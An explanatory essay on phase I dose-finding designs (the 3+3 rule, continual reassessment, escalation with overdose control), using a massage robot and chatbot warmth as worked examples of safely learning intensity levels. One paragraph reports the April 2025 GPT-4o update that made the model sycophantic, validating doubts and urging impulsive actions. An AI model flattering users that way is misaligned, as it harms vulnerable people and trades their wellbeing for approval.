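# Clinical dose-finding designs as a model for safely learning how much people want

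## Why is it risky to learn by trial how much a person wants?

Dose-finding is the part of clinical research that determines how much of a treatment people should get. Doctors give a low dose to a few people, watch what happens, and choose the next dose based on the results. Phase I trials, the first tests of a new drug in humans, have worked this way for decades, and statisticians have worked out in detail how fast a trial should raise the dose and when it should stop.

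Some AI systems face a similar choice. A care robot has to decide how hard to press, a reminder app how often to send messages, and a chatbot how warm to be. Each choice is a step on an ordered scale, called an *intensity level*. In a drug trial, the intensity level is the dose level. Trial methodologists already use "dose" about this broadly. *Enhancing reporting quality and impact of early phase dose-finding clinical trials* (Yap, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2023) counts frequency, intensity and duration as parts of a dose, and its reporting guideline covers devices and digital therapies as well as drugs.

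Asking people how much they want is the obvious alternative to trying levels on them. In December 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users can set each one to Less, Default or More, according to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. This is probably good enough for many users, because someone who picks More can judge the result within a few messages and switch back.

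Asking people what they want works much less well for touch. Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, built a controller for a robot arm that washes a person in bed. They surveyed 98 people about robot contact on 37 regions of the body but concluded that a robot cannot rely on such answers. What people say beforehand can differ from what they feel once the arm touches them, and the feeling changes with speed, duration, posture, clothing and fatigue. People also don't usually think of touch in units of force. When 11 participants gave feedback both in words ("slightly uncomfortable around my abdomen") and as a change in newtons, ten preferred words. This was a small group of young adults without mobility limitations, so it is weak evidence about people who need bed baths, though they would probably prefer words too.

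The robot has to learn from reactions, which means touching someone with a force that may be wrong. Madan and colleagues regard direct experiments on the user as risky, because every correction can require more contact and some of the forces will be excessive. Their robot pulls back after a complaint and tries out its next behaviour in a simulation. But the simulation needs a comfort limit for each body part, and the first limits are guesses about people in general that only the person in the bed can correct. They are set at 70% of a published pain limit and scaled down for regions where fewer survey participants accepted touch.

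A chatbot can also go too far. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and lists mental health and emotional over-reliance among the company's concerns. Before the launch, a small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt it was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, then began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's weekly users at the time as 500 million. The parallel with a drug trial is loose, because OpenAI had not set out to raise sycophancy by one step; several changes had combined to produce it. But the company had measured whether people liked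 the new level and had no specific test for whether it was bad for them.

### Harm and liking are two different curves

The chance of harming someone depends on the intensity level, and so does how much a person likes it. A system that starts with no information can't predict either.

Designers of trials usually assume that harm never decreases as the level rises, which is called *monotonicity*. Under this assumption, if level 4 turns out to be dangerous, nobody needs to test level 5, and if something goes wrong, the safe response is always to lower the level. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) formalizes this assumption for search algorithms that must keep harm from exceeding a threshold *h*. Harm is written as *f*(*s*, *x*), where *s* is a "safety variable", such as the dose of a drug or the speed of a robot, and *x* is everything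 else that matters, such as the patient's characteristics. For any fixed *x*, raising *s* never lowers *f*, and *s* = 0 is always safe, so the algorithm can start there and return there if necessary.

The assumption that a higher dose does more harm is natural for drugs that kill cells, but a bit less secure for human contact. A chatbot at its coldest setting could plausibly hurt a user in distress more than a mildly friendly one would.

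Often, though, the liking curve rises to a peak and then falls. For example, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compared five strengths of chatbot warmth in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* and found a moderate one the most appealing. The peak is at the level the person likes most, called their *ideal point*.

The ideal point is on the liking curve and the safety limit is on the harm curve, so knowing one does not reveal the other. If a person's ideal point is well below the limit, a search that climbs to the limit does not benefit them and exposes them to levels that are harmless but unpleasant. If their ideal point is above the limit, they will ask for more than is safe, and a system that follows their ratings will supply it.

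Classical cancer trials can choose a dose from the harm curve alone. *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Bartroff and Lai, 2011) explains that the drug is usually a cell poison whose benefit tends to grow with the dose, so doctors accept some toxicity to get a substantial effect. If benefit keeps growing with the dose, the best dose is the highest one that patients can tolerate. The harm curve is no longer enough to find the best dose when the benefit peaks.

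### What happens in a phase I trial

A phase I trial typically enrols 20 to 100 people and lasts several months, according to *Step 3*, a guide from the US drug regulator, the FDA. Most participants are healthy volunteers. Cancer drugs are the exception, because many are too toxic to give to healthy people. Researchers usually test them on patients whose disease has not responded to standard treatment, as *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* explains. *Evolving or Immutable* (Stockton, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 437 trials of drugs for solid tumours, in which the median patient had already had three lines of therapy.

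Patients in phase I cancer trials risk serious harm for a small chance of benefit. Among the 738 phase I participants pooled in the meta-analysis *Outcomes Among Racial and Ethnic Minority Patients With Advanced Cancers*, 19.7% had severe side effects in the blood, 27.8% had severe side effects elsewhere in the body, and 0.9% died from the treatment. *Phase I oncology trials incorporating patient choice of dose* cites estimates that the drug works for no more than 5% of patients in phase I cancer studies.

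Before the first patient arrives, the designers fix a series of increasing dose levels. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 197 trials in which the median number of levels was five and the range was two to twelve. The designers also define a *harm event*, an outcome that they declare unacceptable in advance. In a drug trial this is called a dose-limiting toxicity, or DLT. According to *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016), the protocol usually lists the adverse events that count, typically those that the drug may have caused, and doctors watch for them during the first cycle of treatment. Each participant then contributes a single yes-or-no result, which records whether they had a DLT.

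The designers also set a *target rate*, the share of harm events they accept at the dose they finally choose. Wheeler and colleagues report that it is often between 20% and 35%, and has been as high as 40% in some trials. It depends on how serious the disease is and what other treatments exist. The designers set one rate for everybody, although patients may well weigh the risk differently. *Phase I oncology trials incorporating patient choice of dose* describes a trial that let patients choose their dose within limits, in which 76% used the option and 28% took the highest dose on offer.

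The trial aims to find the *maximum tolerated dose* (MTD). Some designs define this as the highest level whose harm rate does not exceed the target rate, and others as the level whose harm rate is closest to the target, even if it is above it. Participants usually enter in *cohorts*, small groups who all get the same level before the next one is chosen. Wheeler and colleagues note that cohorts of one give better results, while larger cohorts shorten the trial. Larger cohorts also expose several people at once to a danger that nobody has seen yet. After two disastrous phase I trials, of the drugs TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474, Wheeler and colleagues insist on safeguards for monitoring any cohort of two or more.

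An *overshoot* occurs when the trial, while it is still learning, gives someone a level above the harm limit. This depends only on the level, so a patient who gets too high a dose has had an overshoot even if they feel fine, and illness at an acceptable dose doesn't count as one.

### A massage robot with five pressure levels

An invented example makes this easier to follow. Suppose a company builds a massage robot with five levels of pressure. Real robots of this kind exist: in *Digital Modeling of Massage Techniques and Reproduction by Robotic Arms* (2024), an arm pressed with about 32 newtons on average and 43 at most, on a soft mannequin, which cannot complain. The invented company has to work with customers. Its harm event is a "stop": the customer either calls for the robot to stop or has pain the next day. The company accepts a target rate of 20%. The true stop rates, which the company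 does not know, are these:

| Pressure level | True stop rate | Relation to the 20% target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | below |
| 2 | 10% | below |
| 3 | 20% | equal: this level is the MTD |
| 4 | 30% | above: an overshoot |
| 5 | 50% | above: an overshoot |

Level 3 is the MTD under both definitions, but the two definitions can give different answers. If the target rate were 28%, level 3 would still be the highest level within the target, but level 4 would have the rate closest to it.

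A real massage company would surely want far fewer stops than one in five. The example uses 20% because Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used that target to compare eleven trial designs, and it is within the range where those designs normally operate. The table also covers only harm, not which level each customer likes best. One customer may like level 2 best, while another may love level 5 and ache the next morning.

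### Learning fast and protecting people pull apart

Suppose the company has 30 customers to learn from and assigns six to each level. On average, about seven would stop, and 12 would get a pressure above the limit. The company would still learn little, because the chance of two or fewer stops among six customers is 90% at level 3 and 74% at level 4. Telling a 20% stop rate from a 30% one by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference) takes roughly 290 people at each of the two levels. All 290 people at level 4 would get a pressure above the limit, and about 87 of them would stop.

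The company could instead keep all 30 at level 1. It would expect one or two stops but would learn almost nothing about level 3.

Trial statisticians know this conflict well. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2019) names two aims for a trial, finding the MTD and treating as many participants as possible at it, and describes the tension between them as a trade-off between treatment and experimentation. Bartroff and Lai speak of individual and collective ethics, and express the two in a single quantity that a trial should make as small as possible on average:

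*h*(η, *x*₁) + *h*(η, *x*₂) + … + *h*(η, *x*ₙ) + *g*(η̂, η)

Here η is the true MTD, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the doses given to the *n* participants, in order. Each *h* measures how bad a dose is for the person who takes it, and can count an overdose as worse than an underdose of the same size. The final term, *g*, measures how bad the trial's estimate of the MTD, η̂, will be for later patients. A doctor who cares only about the present patient will always give the dose that currently looks best, while a researcher who cares only about *g* will pick doses for the information they yield, including some that are bad for the person taking them.

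The exact minimum is too hard to compute, so Bartroff and Lai look one patient ahead. They choose the dose that minimises the expected loss to the present patient plus λ times the expected loss to the next one, who benefits from the present patient's result. The weight λ can be greater than 1 because the next patient represents all the later ones. The mathematics doesn't determine λ, so somebody has to choose it by deciding how much risk one person may carry for the benefit of others.

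Caution can also do harm. Bartroff and Lai note that cancer trials which start low and raise the dose slowly have given substantial numbers of patients doses that later proved too weak to help. That is a serious loss for someone with an advanced tumour and few options left, whereas a massage customer who gets too little pressure only has a dull half hour. This suggests that a system learning about comfort or taste can increase intensity more slowly than a cancer trial does.

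The company can't avoid overshoot altogether, though. *A theoretical framework for early human studies* argues that a study which has to locate the boundaries of a treatment will, if researchers run it properly, give some participants inactive or excessive doses. The same is true of testing the robot. Unless the company is willing to guess the shape of the harm curve from the lower levels, it can't know that level 3 is the limit until some customers have tried level 4. But it can control how many customers try level 4, and how much it learns before they do.

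## How does the 3+3 rule decide when to go higher?

The 3+3 rule is the oldest of the commonly used phase I designs, and running it takes no more mathematics than counting to six. Researchers give the lowest dose level to a cohort of three people and wait to see how many have a harm event. Their next step depends only on that number:

- If nobody has one, the next three people get the next level up.
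- If one person does, three more people get the same level. The trial goes up if all three of them are fine, and stops if any of them has a harm event.
- If two or three people do, the trial stops.

When the trial stops, the researchers recommend the level below as the maximum tolerated dose. In this simple version, the trial only moves upwards. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also describe a more careful version, in which six people must have tried a level before the researchers recommend it. If only three have tried it, three more receive it. If two or more of the six have a harm event, the researchers move down another level and check it the same way.

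The rule determines when to raise the dose but not by how much. *Design and Analysis of Phase I Clinical Trials* (Storer, 1989) describes the most popular dose spacing of the time, in which the dose doubles at the first step and is then multiplied by 1.67, 1.5 and 1.33. A trial starting at 10 mg would go on to 20, 33, 50 and 67 mg.

The rule goes back at least to a 1973 publication by Carter, and Storer calls its development largely ad hoc. He found that trial protocols rarely specified a target harm rate, and took 33% as the closest to what seemed to be intended. He then calculated where trials would stop for given true harm rates. In a fairly favourable case, with a steep harm curve and a starting dose close to the target, 38.5% of trials stopped at a level with a harm rate of 27%, and 40.4% stopped one level higher, where the rate was 50%. Storer counted the stopping level itself as the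 MTD, as some trials then did, so about four in ten of these trials would have recommended a dose that harms half the patients. Recommending the level below avoids this error but results in more recommendations that are too low. Storer concluded that the rule does not make trials stop near 33% or any other particular harm rate.

### The chance of going up

Suppose everyone at a given level has the same chance *p* of a harm event, and one person's result does not affect another's. The trial can go up from this level in two ways.

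All of the first three people may be fine, which has a chance of (1 − *p*)³. Or exactly one of them has a harm event and the next three are all fine. The chance of exactly one in three is 3*p*(1 − *p*)², because any of the three can be the unlucky one, and the chance that the next three are fine is again (1 − *p*)³. Multiplying these gives 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵, so in total:

chance of going up = (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵

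If a dose level harms 30% of people, the probability that the trial goes higher is 0.343 + 0.151 = 0.494, so it is about as likely to go higher as to stop there.

The massage company from the previous section is looking for level 3. If it used the simple version of the rule, these would be its chances:

| Pressure level | True stop rate | Chance that the company tries it | Chance of going up from it | Chance that the company recommends it |
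|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 97.3% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 97.3% | 90.6% | 25.7% |
| 3 (the MTD) | 20% | 88.2% | 70.9% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 30% | 62.5% | 49.4% | 25.6% |
| 5 | 50% | 30.9% | 17.2% | 5.3% |

There is no level 6, so "going up" from level 5 means recommending level 5. In the remaining 2.7% of runs, the company stops at level 1 and recommends no level.

To end up with level 3, the company has to go up from levels 1, 2 and 3 and then stop at level 4. The chance of this is 0.973 × 0.906 × 0.709 × 0.506, or about 32%. The rule recommends too high a level in 31% of runs and too low a level in 35%. Picking one of the five levels at random would be right 20% of the time. The careful version does only slightly better than the standard rule, finding level 3 in 33% of runs and going too high in 27%. *Target toxicity design for phase I dose finding* (2021) cites simulations in which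 the 3+3 rule found the MTD in as few as 30% of trials, so real trials may do no better than this invented one.

The rule is fairly gentle on customers, though. On average, the simple version uses about 15 customers, of whom four get a pressure above the limit and fewer than three stop. The last two figures are less than half those for the plan that gave each level to six customers. This is mostly because the rule ends early, which is also why the company learns so little from it.

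### Why the answer is so often wrong

Some of the difficulty would affect any design. The stop rates at levels 3 and 4 are only ten percentage points apart, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found that all the designs they compared did much better when the MTD differed clearly from the neighbouring doses. But the 3+3 rule also has its own weaknesses.

The rule has no target rate. The massage company would run the same trial whether it could accept at most 10% of customers stopping or at most 30%, and in either case it would recommend the right level only 26% of the time. A company that wanted at most one stop in fifty would be even worse off, because the rule has a 91% chance of going up from a level where one customer in ten stops. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), the problem is that users of the rule get a particular balance of risks without having stated which balance they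 wanted.

Hather and Mackey (2008) report in *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design* that clinicians generally believe the rule finds a dose that harms between 17% (one in six) and 33% (two in six) of patients. They argue that this is only partly right, because the rate the rule tends towards depends on the unknown shape of the harm curve. They cite one earlier analysis that put this rate between 19% and 29% for three different curves. In the simulations by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the rate was about 17% for the careful version of the rule.

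The rule also gathers very little evidence about each level, because no more than six people ever try one. *Bayesian Optimal Interval Design* (Yuan, Hess and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertain six results are. One harm event among six people gives an estimated rate of 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 64.1%. With three events among six, the true rate could still be as low as 11.8%. In the simple version of the rule, the company may recommend a level that only three people have tried. Even if all three were fine, the same kind of interval reaches up to 71%.

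Hather and Mackey calculated the worst case, in which every level up to some point is harmless and every level beyond it harms a fixed share of people. If that share is 25%, the careful version has a 57% chance of recommending a harmful level. Some trials save time by giving each level to a single person until the first harm event, then switching to cohorts, which raises the worst-case chance to 74%.

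Another weakness is that each decision uses only the results from the current level. Suppose one of six customers stopped at level 2 and none of three stopped at level 3. The company moves to level 4, just as it would if nobody had stopped at level 2.

This can lead to perverse recommendations. *Dose-Escalation Trial Protocols that Extend Naturally to Admit Titration* (2025) compares two trials, each with six people at each of two levels. In the first, one person at each level has a harm event. In the second, nobody has one at the lower level and two people have one at the higher level. Both trials have two harm events, but the second is more reassuring, because a person who can't tolerate the lower level presumably couldn't tolerate the higher one either. Yet the rule recommends the higher level in the first trial and the lower level in the second. The paper finds this flaw in every 3+3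 trial with more than one level, and remarks that statisticians had overlooked it through decades of severe criticism of the rule.

The final choice is more consistent with the results from all the levels than the individual decisions are. Hather and Mackey compare it with isotonic regression, a method that adjusts the observed harm rates so that they never fall as the level rises. They prove that the careful version always recommends the highest level whose adjusted rate is within the target, for any target from one in six up to just under one in three. But this also means that a team that accepts 17% harm gets the same recommendation from the same results as a team that accepts 32%.

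Missing data is also a problem. Yuan and colleagues point out that the rule has no instruction for four or five results, although patients often drop out or can't be evaluated. The massage company would face this problem whenever a customer didn't answer the next-day question about pain.

### The case for the rule

Hather and Mackey criticize the rule but also defend it. They write that it has "served drug development relatively well", is easy for clinics to carry out and assumes no particular shape for the harm curve. They also think the simulations used against it are somewhat unfair, because these usually fix all the dose levels in advance, whereas investigators testing a drug in humans for the first time often prefer to fix only the first dose and choose later steps based on the harm they see. Researchers also commonly treat another 12 to 18 patients at the chosen dose before phase II,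 which makes up for some of the missing evidence. Yuan and colleagues reply that the rule gives no guidance on what to do if those extra patients show that the dose is wrong, so researchers have to improvise.

Yuan and colleagues, who propose a rival design, agree that the rule dominates mainly because it is simple and transparent. Doctors can read every possible decision before the trial starts and judge whether it makes clinical sense, while many of them see the more mathematical designs as a black box. This is an advantage, but only for judging individual decisions. *Target toxicity design for phase I dose finding* argues that people need extensive simulations to learn how the rule performs over a whole trial. A doctor who reads the three instructions probably won't guess that the trial moves to a higher dose half the time from a level that harms 30% of patients.

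Its defenders also call the rule safe, and Stockton and colleagues list low rates of treatment-related death among its advantages. One drawback of this caution is that many patients get too little of the drug, which *TWICEBEE* (2026) gives as one reason cancer researchers have been moving away from the rule. Storer's results also suggest that the rule isn't unusually safe. He found several alternatives that exposed nearly as small a share of patients to high doses, including one that treats one patient at a time and raises the dose only after two in a row have tolerated it.

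*Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) reviews 256 trials and concludes that the rule "functioned well in the real world". The data can't really show this, because nobody knows the true MTD in a real trial, so a review can't count how often the researchers found it. In addition, 48% of the dose-raising trials never reached an MTD. The evidence for the newer designs has a similar gap. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) notes that statisticians have tested many of them mainly in simulations and have rarely shown that they do better under real conditions.

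### How many trials still use it

Stockton and colleagues found the 3+3 rule in 80.5% of 353 dose-raising trials for solid tumours that began enrolling between 2010 and 2020. Li and colleagues found it in 74% of the trials published from 2020 to 2022, down from 88% in an earlier review.

In the newest count, a review cited by Riviere and colleagues, the share is much lower: 40% of industry-sponsored trial protocols from 2021 to 2024 used the 3+3 rule. Another 32% used the Bayesian optimal interval design, a newer method that is almost as simple to run. The review covered 367 trials, and the share using Bayesian designs of any kind had risen from 48% to 75%, according to a post by one of its authors reproduced in OncoDaily's *Vivek Subbiah*.

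These counts don't form a single trend because published results describe trials designed years earlier, and drug companies may have changed their methods faster than universities. Riviere and colleagues also cite a review of protocols from 2017 to 2023 in which only 19% used one of the newer statistical designs. Still, use of the 3+3 rule has probably declined, at least in industry, though *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes designs like it as still widely used.

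Riviere and colleagues suggest several reasons why the change to newer designs has taken so long. Many of these designs lack usable software, and the doctors and safety boards who would have to approve them often don't know them well. The software problem would matter much less for a massage robot, which could run a long calculation after every customer as easily as it could apply the 3+3 rule.

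## How does continual reassessment use every result to choose the next level?

The continual reassessment method re-estimates the harm rate at every level after each cohort, using all the results so far. The next cohort gets the level whose estimated rate is nearest the target, which is the level the researchers would recommend as the MTD if the trial ended then. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced the method in *Continual reassessment method* (1990), hoping to reconcile experiments on patients with a doctor's duty to treat them well.

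O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, defend this choice on ethical grounds. They argue that an experiment on a patient is acceptable only if its main goal is to benefit that patient, so researchers may not choose a dose to gain information that would help others. In Bartroff and Lai's scheme, this amounts to setting λ, the weight on what later patients gain from the result, to zero.

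### A first guess and one adjustable number

Results at level 2 can only teach the researchers something about level 4 if they assume a connection between the levels. They begin by guessing the harm rate at each level, and statisticians call this list of guesses the *skeleton*. The model then raises every guess to the same power *b*:

harm rate at level *i* = (skeleton rate at level *i*)ᵇ

If the power *b* is 1, the guessed rates don't change. Because the rates are fractions between 0 and 1, a power above 1 lowers them all and a power below 1 raises them. A harm event at any level makes low powers more probable, which raises the estimated rates at every level.

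A curve with one adjustable number will rarely match the true harm curve at all levels. *Continual reassessment method* argues that it only has to fit reasonably well near the target rate, because the trial is looking for one level, not the whole curve. A second adjustable number would make the curve more flexible, but O'Quigley and Conaway point out that the trial ends up giving nearly everyone the same level, and results from a single level can determine only one number. They report simulations in which the curve with one adjustable number worked better for up to about 25 patients, even when a curve with two generated the data.

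Suppose the massage company guesses stop rates of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50% for levels 1 to 5. These are the true rates, but the company doesn't know that. Real trials usually allow any positive power, but to keep the arithmetic short, suppose the company considers only 2, 1 and 0.5 and thinks they are equally likely. It starts at level 1 and goes up one level at a time, with three customers at each level. Nobody stops at level 1 or 2, and one customer stops at level 3.

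The company now works out how probable these results are under each power. If the power is 2, the stop rates at the three levels are 0.25%, 1% and 4%, so the chance of the results is

0.9975³ × 0.99³ × (3 × 0.04 × 0.96²) = 10.7%

The same calculation gives 24.0% for a power of 1 and 6.1% for a power of 0.5. Because the powers were equally likely at first, Bayes' rule says to divide each chance by the sum of all three, 40.8%. The probabilities of the powers become about 26%, 59% and 15%. The estimated stop rate at a level is the average of its three possible rates, weighted by these probabilities:

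| Pressure level | Rate if power is 2 | Rate if power is 1 (skeleton) | Rate if power is 0.5 | Estimate after 9 customers | Estimate after 12 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 5% | 22.4% | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 31.6% | 10.9% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 4% | 20% | 44.7% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 9% | 30% | 54.8% | 28.2% | 22.4% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 40.6% |

After nine customers, level 3 has the estimate nearest the 20% target, so the next three customers also get level 3. If none of them stops, the estimates fall to the values in the last column. Level 4's estimate is then 2.4 percentage points from the target and level 3's is 5.5 points away, so the company moves up to level 4.

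The 3+3 rule would have made the same decisions here. The methods differ in the previous section's case, where the 3+3 rule moved to level 4 although one of six customers had stopped at level 2. Continual reassessment counts that stop, estimates 18.9% for level 3 and 27.8% for level 4, and stays at level 3. If only three customers had tried level 2 and none had stopped, the estimate for level 4 would be 15.6% and the company would move to level 4.

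A trial by Dougherty and colleagues (2000) fairly closely resembles the massage example, because its harm event was pain and its target rate was 20%. The researchers gave nalmefene, a drug that counteracts opioids, to patients receiving pain relief after surgery. Oron and Hoff (2012), in *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, report that 18 of the 25 patients got the second of four levels, and three of those 18 had pain. Dougherty and colleagues chose that level.

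### Why the method needs brakes

The original version gave the first patient the level whose skeleton rate was closest to the target. Under this rule, the massage company would start at level 3, before anyone had tried levels 1 and 2. Many trials now start lower, often at the lowest level.

Even a trial that starts low can escalate too quickly, because a few good results at a low level reduce the estimated risk of harm at every level. Wheeler and colleagues describe a leukaemia trial in which none of the first three patients had a harm event at the lowest of five doses. The model's recommendation for the next three patients was the highest dose, 12 times the one just given, but the investigators chose the middle dose.

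Another trial, a prostate cancer study by Mathew and colleagues (2004), did follow such a jump. According to Oron and Hoff, it began at level 3 of six and went straight to level 6 after none of the first six patients had a harm event. Three of the four patients at level 6 had harm events, as did five of six at level 4 and three of six when the trial returned to level 3. In all, half of the 22 patients had a harm event.

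The usual remedy is to forbid skipping untried levels on the way up. The massage company needs this rule too. After three customers at level 1 without a stop, level 3 has the estimate nearest the target (18.1%). After three more at level 2, the nearest estimate is for level 4 (20.5%), a level above the true limit. The company tries levels 2 and 3 first only because of the rule against skipping.

Trials also need a rule for ending early. Wheeler and colleagues suggest ending the trial if there is a high chance, say 90%, that even the lowest level exceeds the target rate. If two of the massage company's first three customers stopped at level 1, that probability would be 94%, so the company would end the trial.

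These precautions are also common outside cancer research. *Early Intravenous Beta-Blockade with Esmolol in Adults with Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* is the protocol for a trial of a drug that can lower blood pressure dangerously. The protocol combines continual reassessment with a first cohort of three patients and a ban on skipping doses.

### Limiting the chance of an overdose

Picking the level nearest the target treats a rate five points too high as no worse than one five points too low. *Cancer phase I clinical trials* (Babb, Rogatko and Zacks, 1998) proposed *escalation with overdose control*, a design that directly controls the probability of an overdose. Researchers set a cap, such as 25%, and give each new patient the highest dose whose probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose is within that cap.

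This would change the massage company's last decision. After 12 customers, the probabilities of the three powers are 41%, 54% and 5%. Level 4 is within the 20% limit only if the power is 2, so the probability that it is too high is 59%. With a cap of 25%, the company stays at level 3. Three people could try level 4 only after another nine customers at level 3, all without a stop. If the true stop rate at level 3 is 20%, the chance of nine customers in a row without a stop is only 13%.

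In *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010) show that a cap of α treats a dose that is too high as (1 − α)/α times as bad as one that is too low by the same amount. A cap of 25% makes an overdose three times as bad, and a cap of 50% makes the two errors equally bad. Designers can use this ratio to choose the cap. If a company thinks a painfully strong massage is nine times as bad as one that is too weak by the same amount, it should set the cap at 10%.

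The cap can change during a trial. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a cancer trial that began in 1999 with a cap of 30% and raised it in small steps to 50%, because a large error becomes less likely as evidence accumulates. They also cite simulations in which overdose control gave fewer patients a dose above the MTD than continual reassessment did. Overdose control took longer than continual reassessment to settle on the right dose, but the delay was smaller with a rising cap than with a fixed one. After 33 patients in the 1999 trial, the 95% interval for the MTD still ran from 160 to 536 mg/m², on a scale from 60 to 600.

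O'Quigley and Conaway see no fundamental difference between overdose control and their own method, which can also penalise estimates above the target more than those below it. The size of the penalty matters a lot in practice, as the massage example shows.

Later versions treat milder reactions as a warning. In Tighiouart and Rogatko's design (*Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades*, 2024), a moderate side effect that doesn't count as a harm event makes the next dose increase smaller. A massage robot could respond to a wince in the same way.

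### When the first guess is wrong

The skeleton is a set of guesses, but setting it too high or too low overall often does little damage, because the power can correct the error. If the massage company had guessed 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30%, it would have made the same decisions. Its estimate for level 3 would have been 17.2% after nine customers, and its estimates for levels 3 and 4 would have been 13.1% and 22.7% after 12.

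O'Quigley and Conaway give a similar example with six levels and a target of 20%. The skeleton put the 20% rate at level 3, but the true rate there was 45%. Two of the first three patients at level 3 had harm events. The seven remaining patients then received level 2, where the true rate was 22%.

The spacing of the guesses is harder to correct. Wages and Petroni (2018), in *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials*, give two examples of bad skeletons. One has rates of 12, 20, 21, 22 and 36%, so the model can hardly distinguish the three middle levels. The other has 1, 20, 85, 90 and 95%, and a trial with a 20% target will tend to stick at level 2 because the estimates for the neighbouring levels are so far from the target. Designers can avoid both problems with an algorithm that calculates the spacing from the target rate, the number of levels, a first guess at the MTD and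 a measure of how far the rate may stray from the target.

The prior probabilities of the powers can also make the method miss the MTD. Oron and Hoff simulated trials with 32 patients and six levels, in which the highest level was the true MTD. The method found the MTD in 41% of runs when the prior was spread fairly widely over the levels, but in 7% when the prior gave the highest level almost no chance.

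In one trial, an optimistic prior nearly led to a serious mistake. Neuenschwander and colleagues (2008) had 15 dose levels and expected the MTD to be around level 10. After 16 patients without a harm event, the estimate had risen to level 12, and the researchers agreed to skip from level 4 to level 7. Both patients treated at level 7 had harm events. Oron and Hoff report that the model still recommended going up to level 9, because its estimate of the MTD had fallen but was still above level 7. The researchers paused the trial, changed the model and penalised overdoses more heavily. Using the new version, they went down to level 6, which they eventually chose.

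### Replaying the AZD3514 trial

In *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology*, James, Symeonides and colleagues (2016) tested the skeleton's effect using real patients' results from a trial of AZD3514, a prostate cancer drug. No patient below the highest dose had met the trial's original definition of a harm event, but nausea and vomiting had made the higher doses hard to tolerate. James and colleagues therefore retrospectively counted moderate or worse nausea or vomiting as a harm event. By this definition, 0 of 6, 0 of 6, 1 of 6, 3 of 6 and 4 of 4 patients had harm events at the five doses. With a limit of 33%, the third dose was the MTD.

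They then replayed the trial with the 3+3 rule and with six skeletons. All of them found the third dose, but they differed in how many patients they needed and what doses those patients got:

| Method | Patients needed | Below the MTD | Above the MTD | Harm events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 rule | 18 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Continual reassessment, "sigmoidal" skeleton | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Continual reassessment, "conservative" skeleton | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
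| Continual reassessment, each of the four other skeletons | 15 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| "Conservative" skeleton with cohorts of three at first | 17 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

James and colleagues conclude that continual reassessment is more efficient, but the last row weakens this conclusion. Continual reassessment had used cohorts of two until the first harm event, while the 3+3 rule used cohorts of three. When they gave the conservative skeleton the same first cohorts as the 3+3 rule, nearly all of its advantage disappeared. Much of the gain seems to have come from the smaller cohorts. The replay also covers only one drug and one order of patients, so it cannot show how often each method would succeed.

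The same researchers addressed that problem in a follow-up, *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models* (James, Symeonides and colleagues, 2021). They simulated 1,000 trials for each of eight harm curves and at first used cohorts of three for both methods. On the AZD3514 curve, the 3+3 rule found the MTD in 64.9% of trials. Continual reassessment found it in 34.8% to 71.7% of trials, depending on the skeleton, and only two of the six skeletons did better than the 3+3 rule.

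Averaged over all eight curves, every skeleton chose the correct level more often than the rule did, in 54% to 64% of trials against 50%. But the skeletons recommended too high a level in 14% to 31% of trials, compared with 5% for the rule. Recommending too high a level matters more for a massage robot than for a cancer drug, because a customer loses less than a patient when the level is too low. The follow-up also found that a skeleton that matches the true curve is not always the best. When the true curve was sigmoidal, the sigmoidal skeleton found the MTD in 33% of trials and the conservative skeleton in 50%. Designers should therefore choose a skeleton by simulating its performance, even if they have a good idea of the true rates.

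### When the order of arrival matters

In Wages and Petroni's simulations of a 24-patient trial, continual reassessment found the MTD 60% of the time and gave it to an average of 11 patients. Oron and Hoff object that such averages don't show how much individual trials differ. In one of their scenarios, an average of about 8.5 of the 15 cohorts after the first got the MTD, but in 14% of runs two or fewer did. In another, every run started at the MTD, and a fifth of them left that level and never returned.

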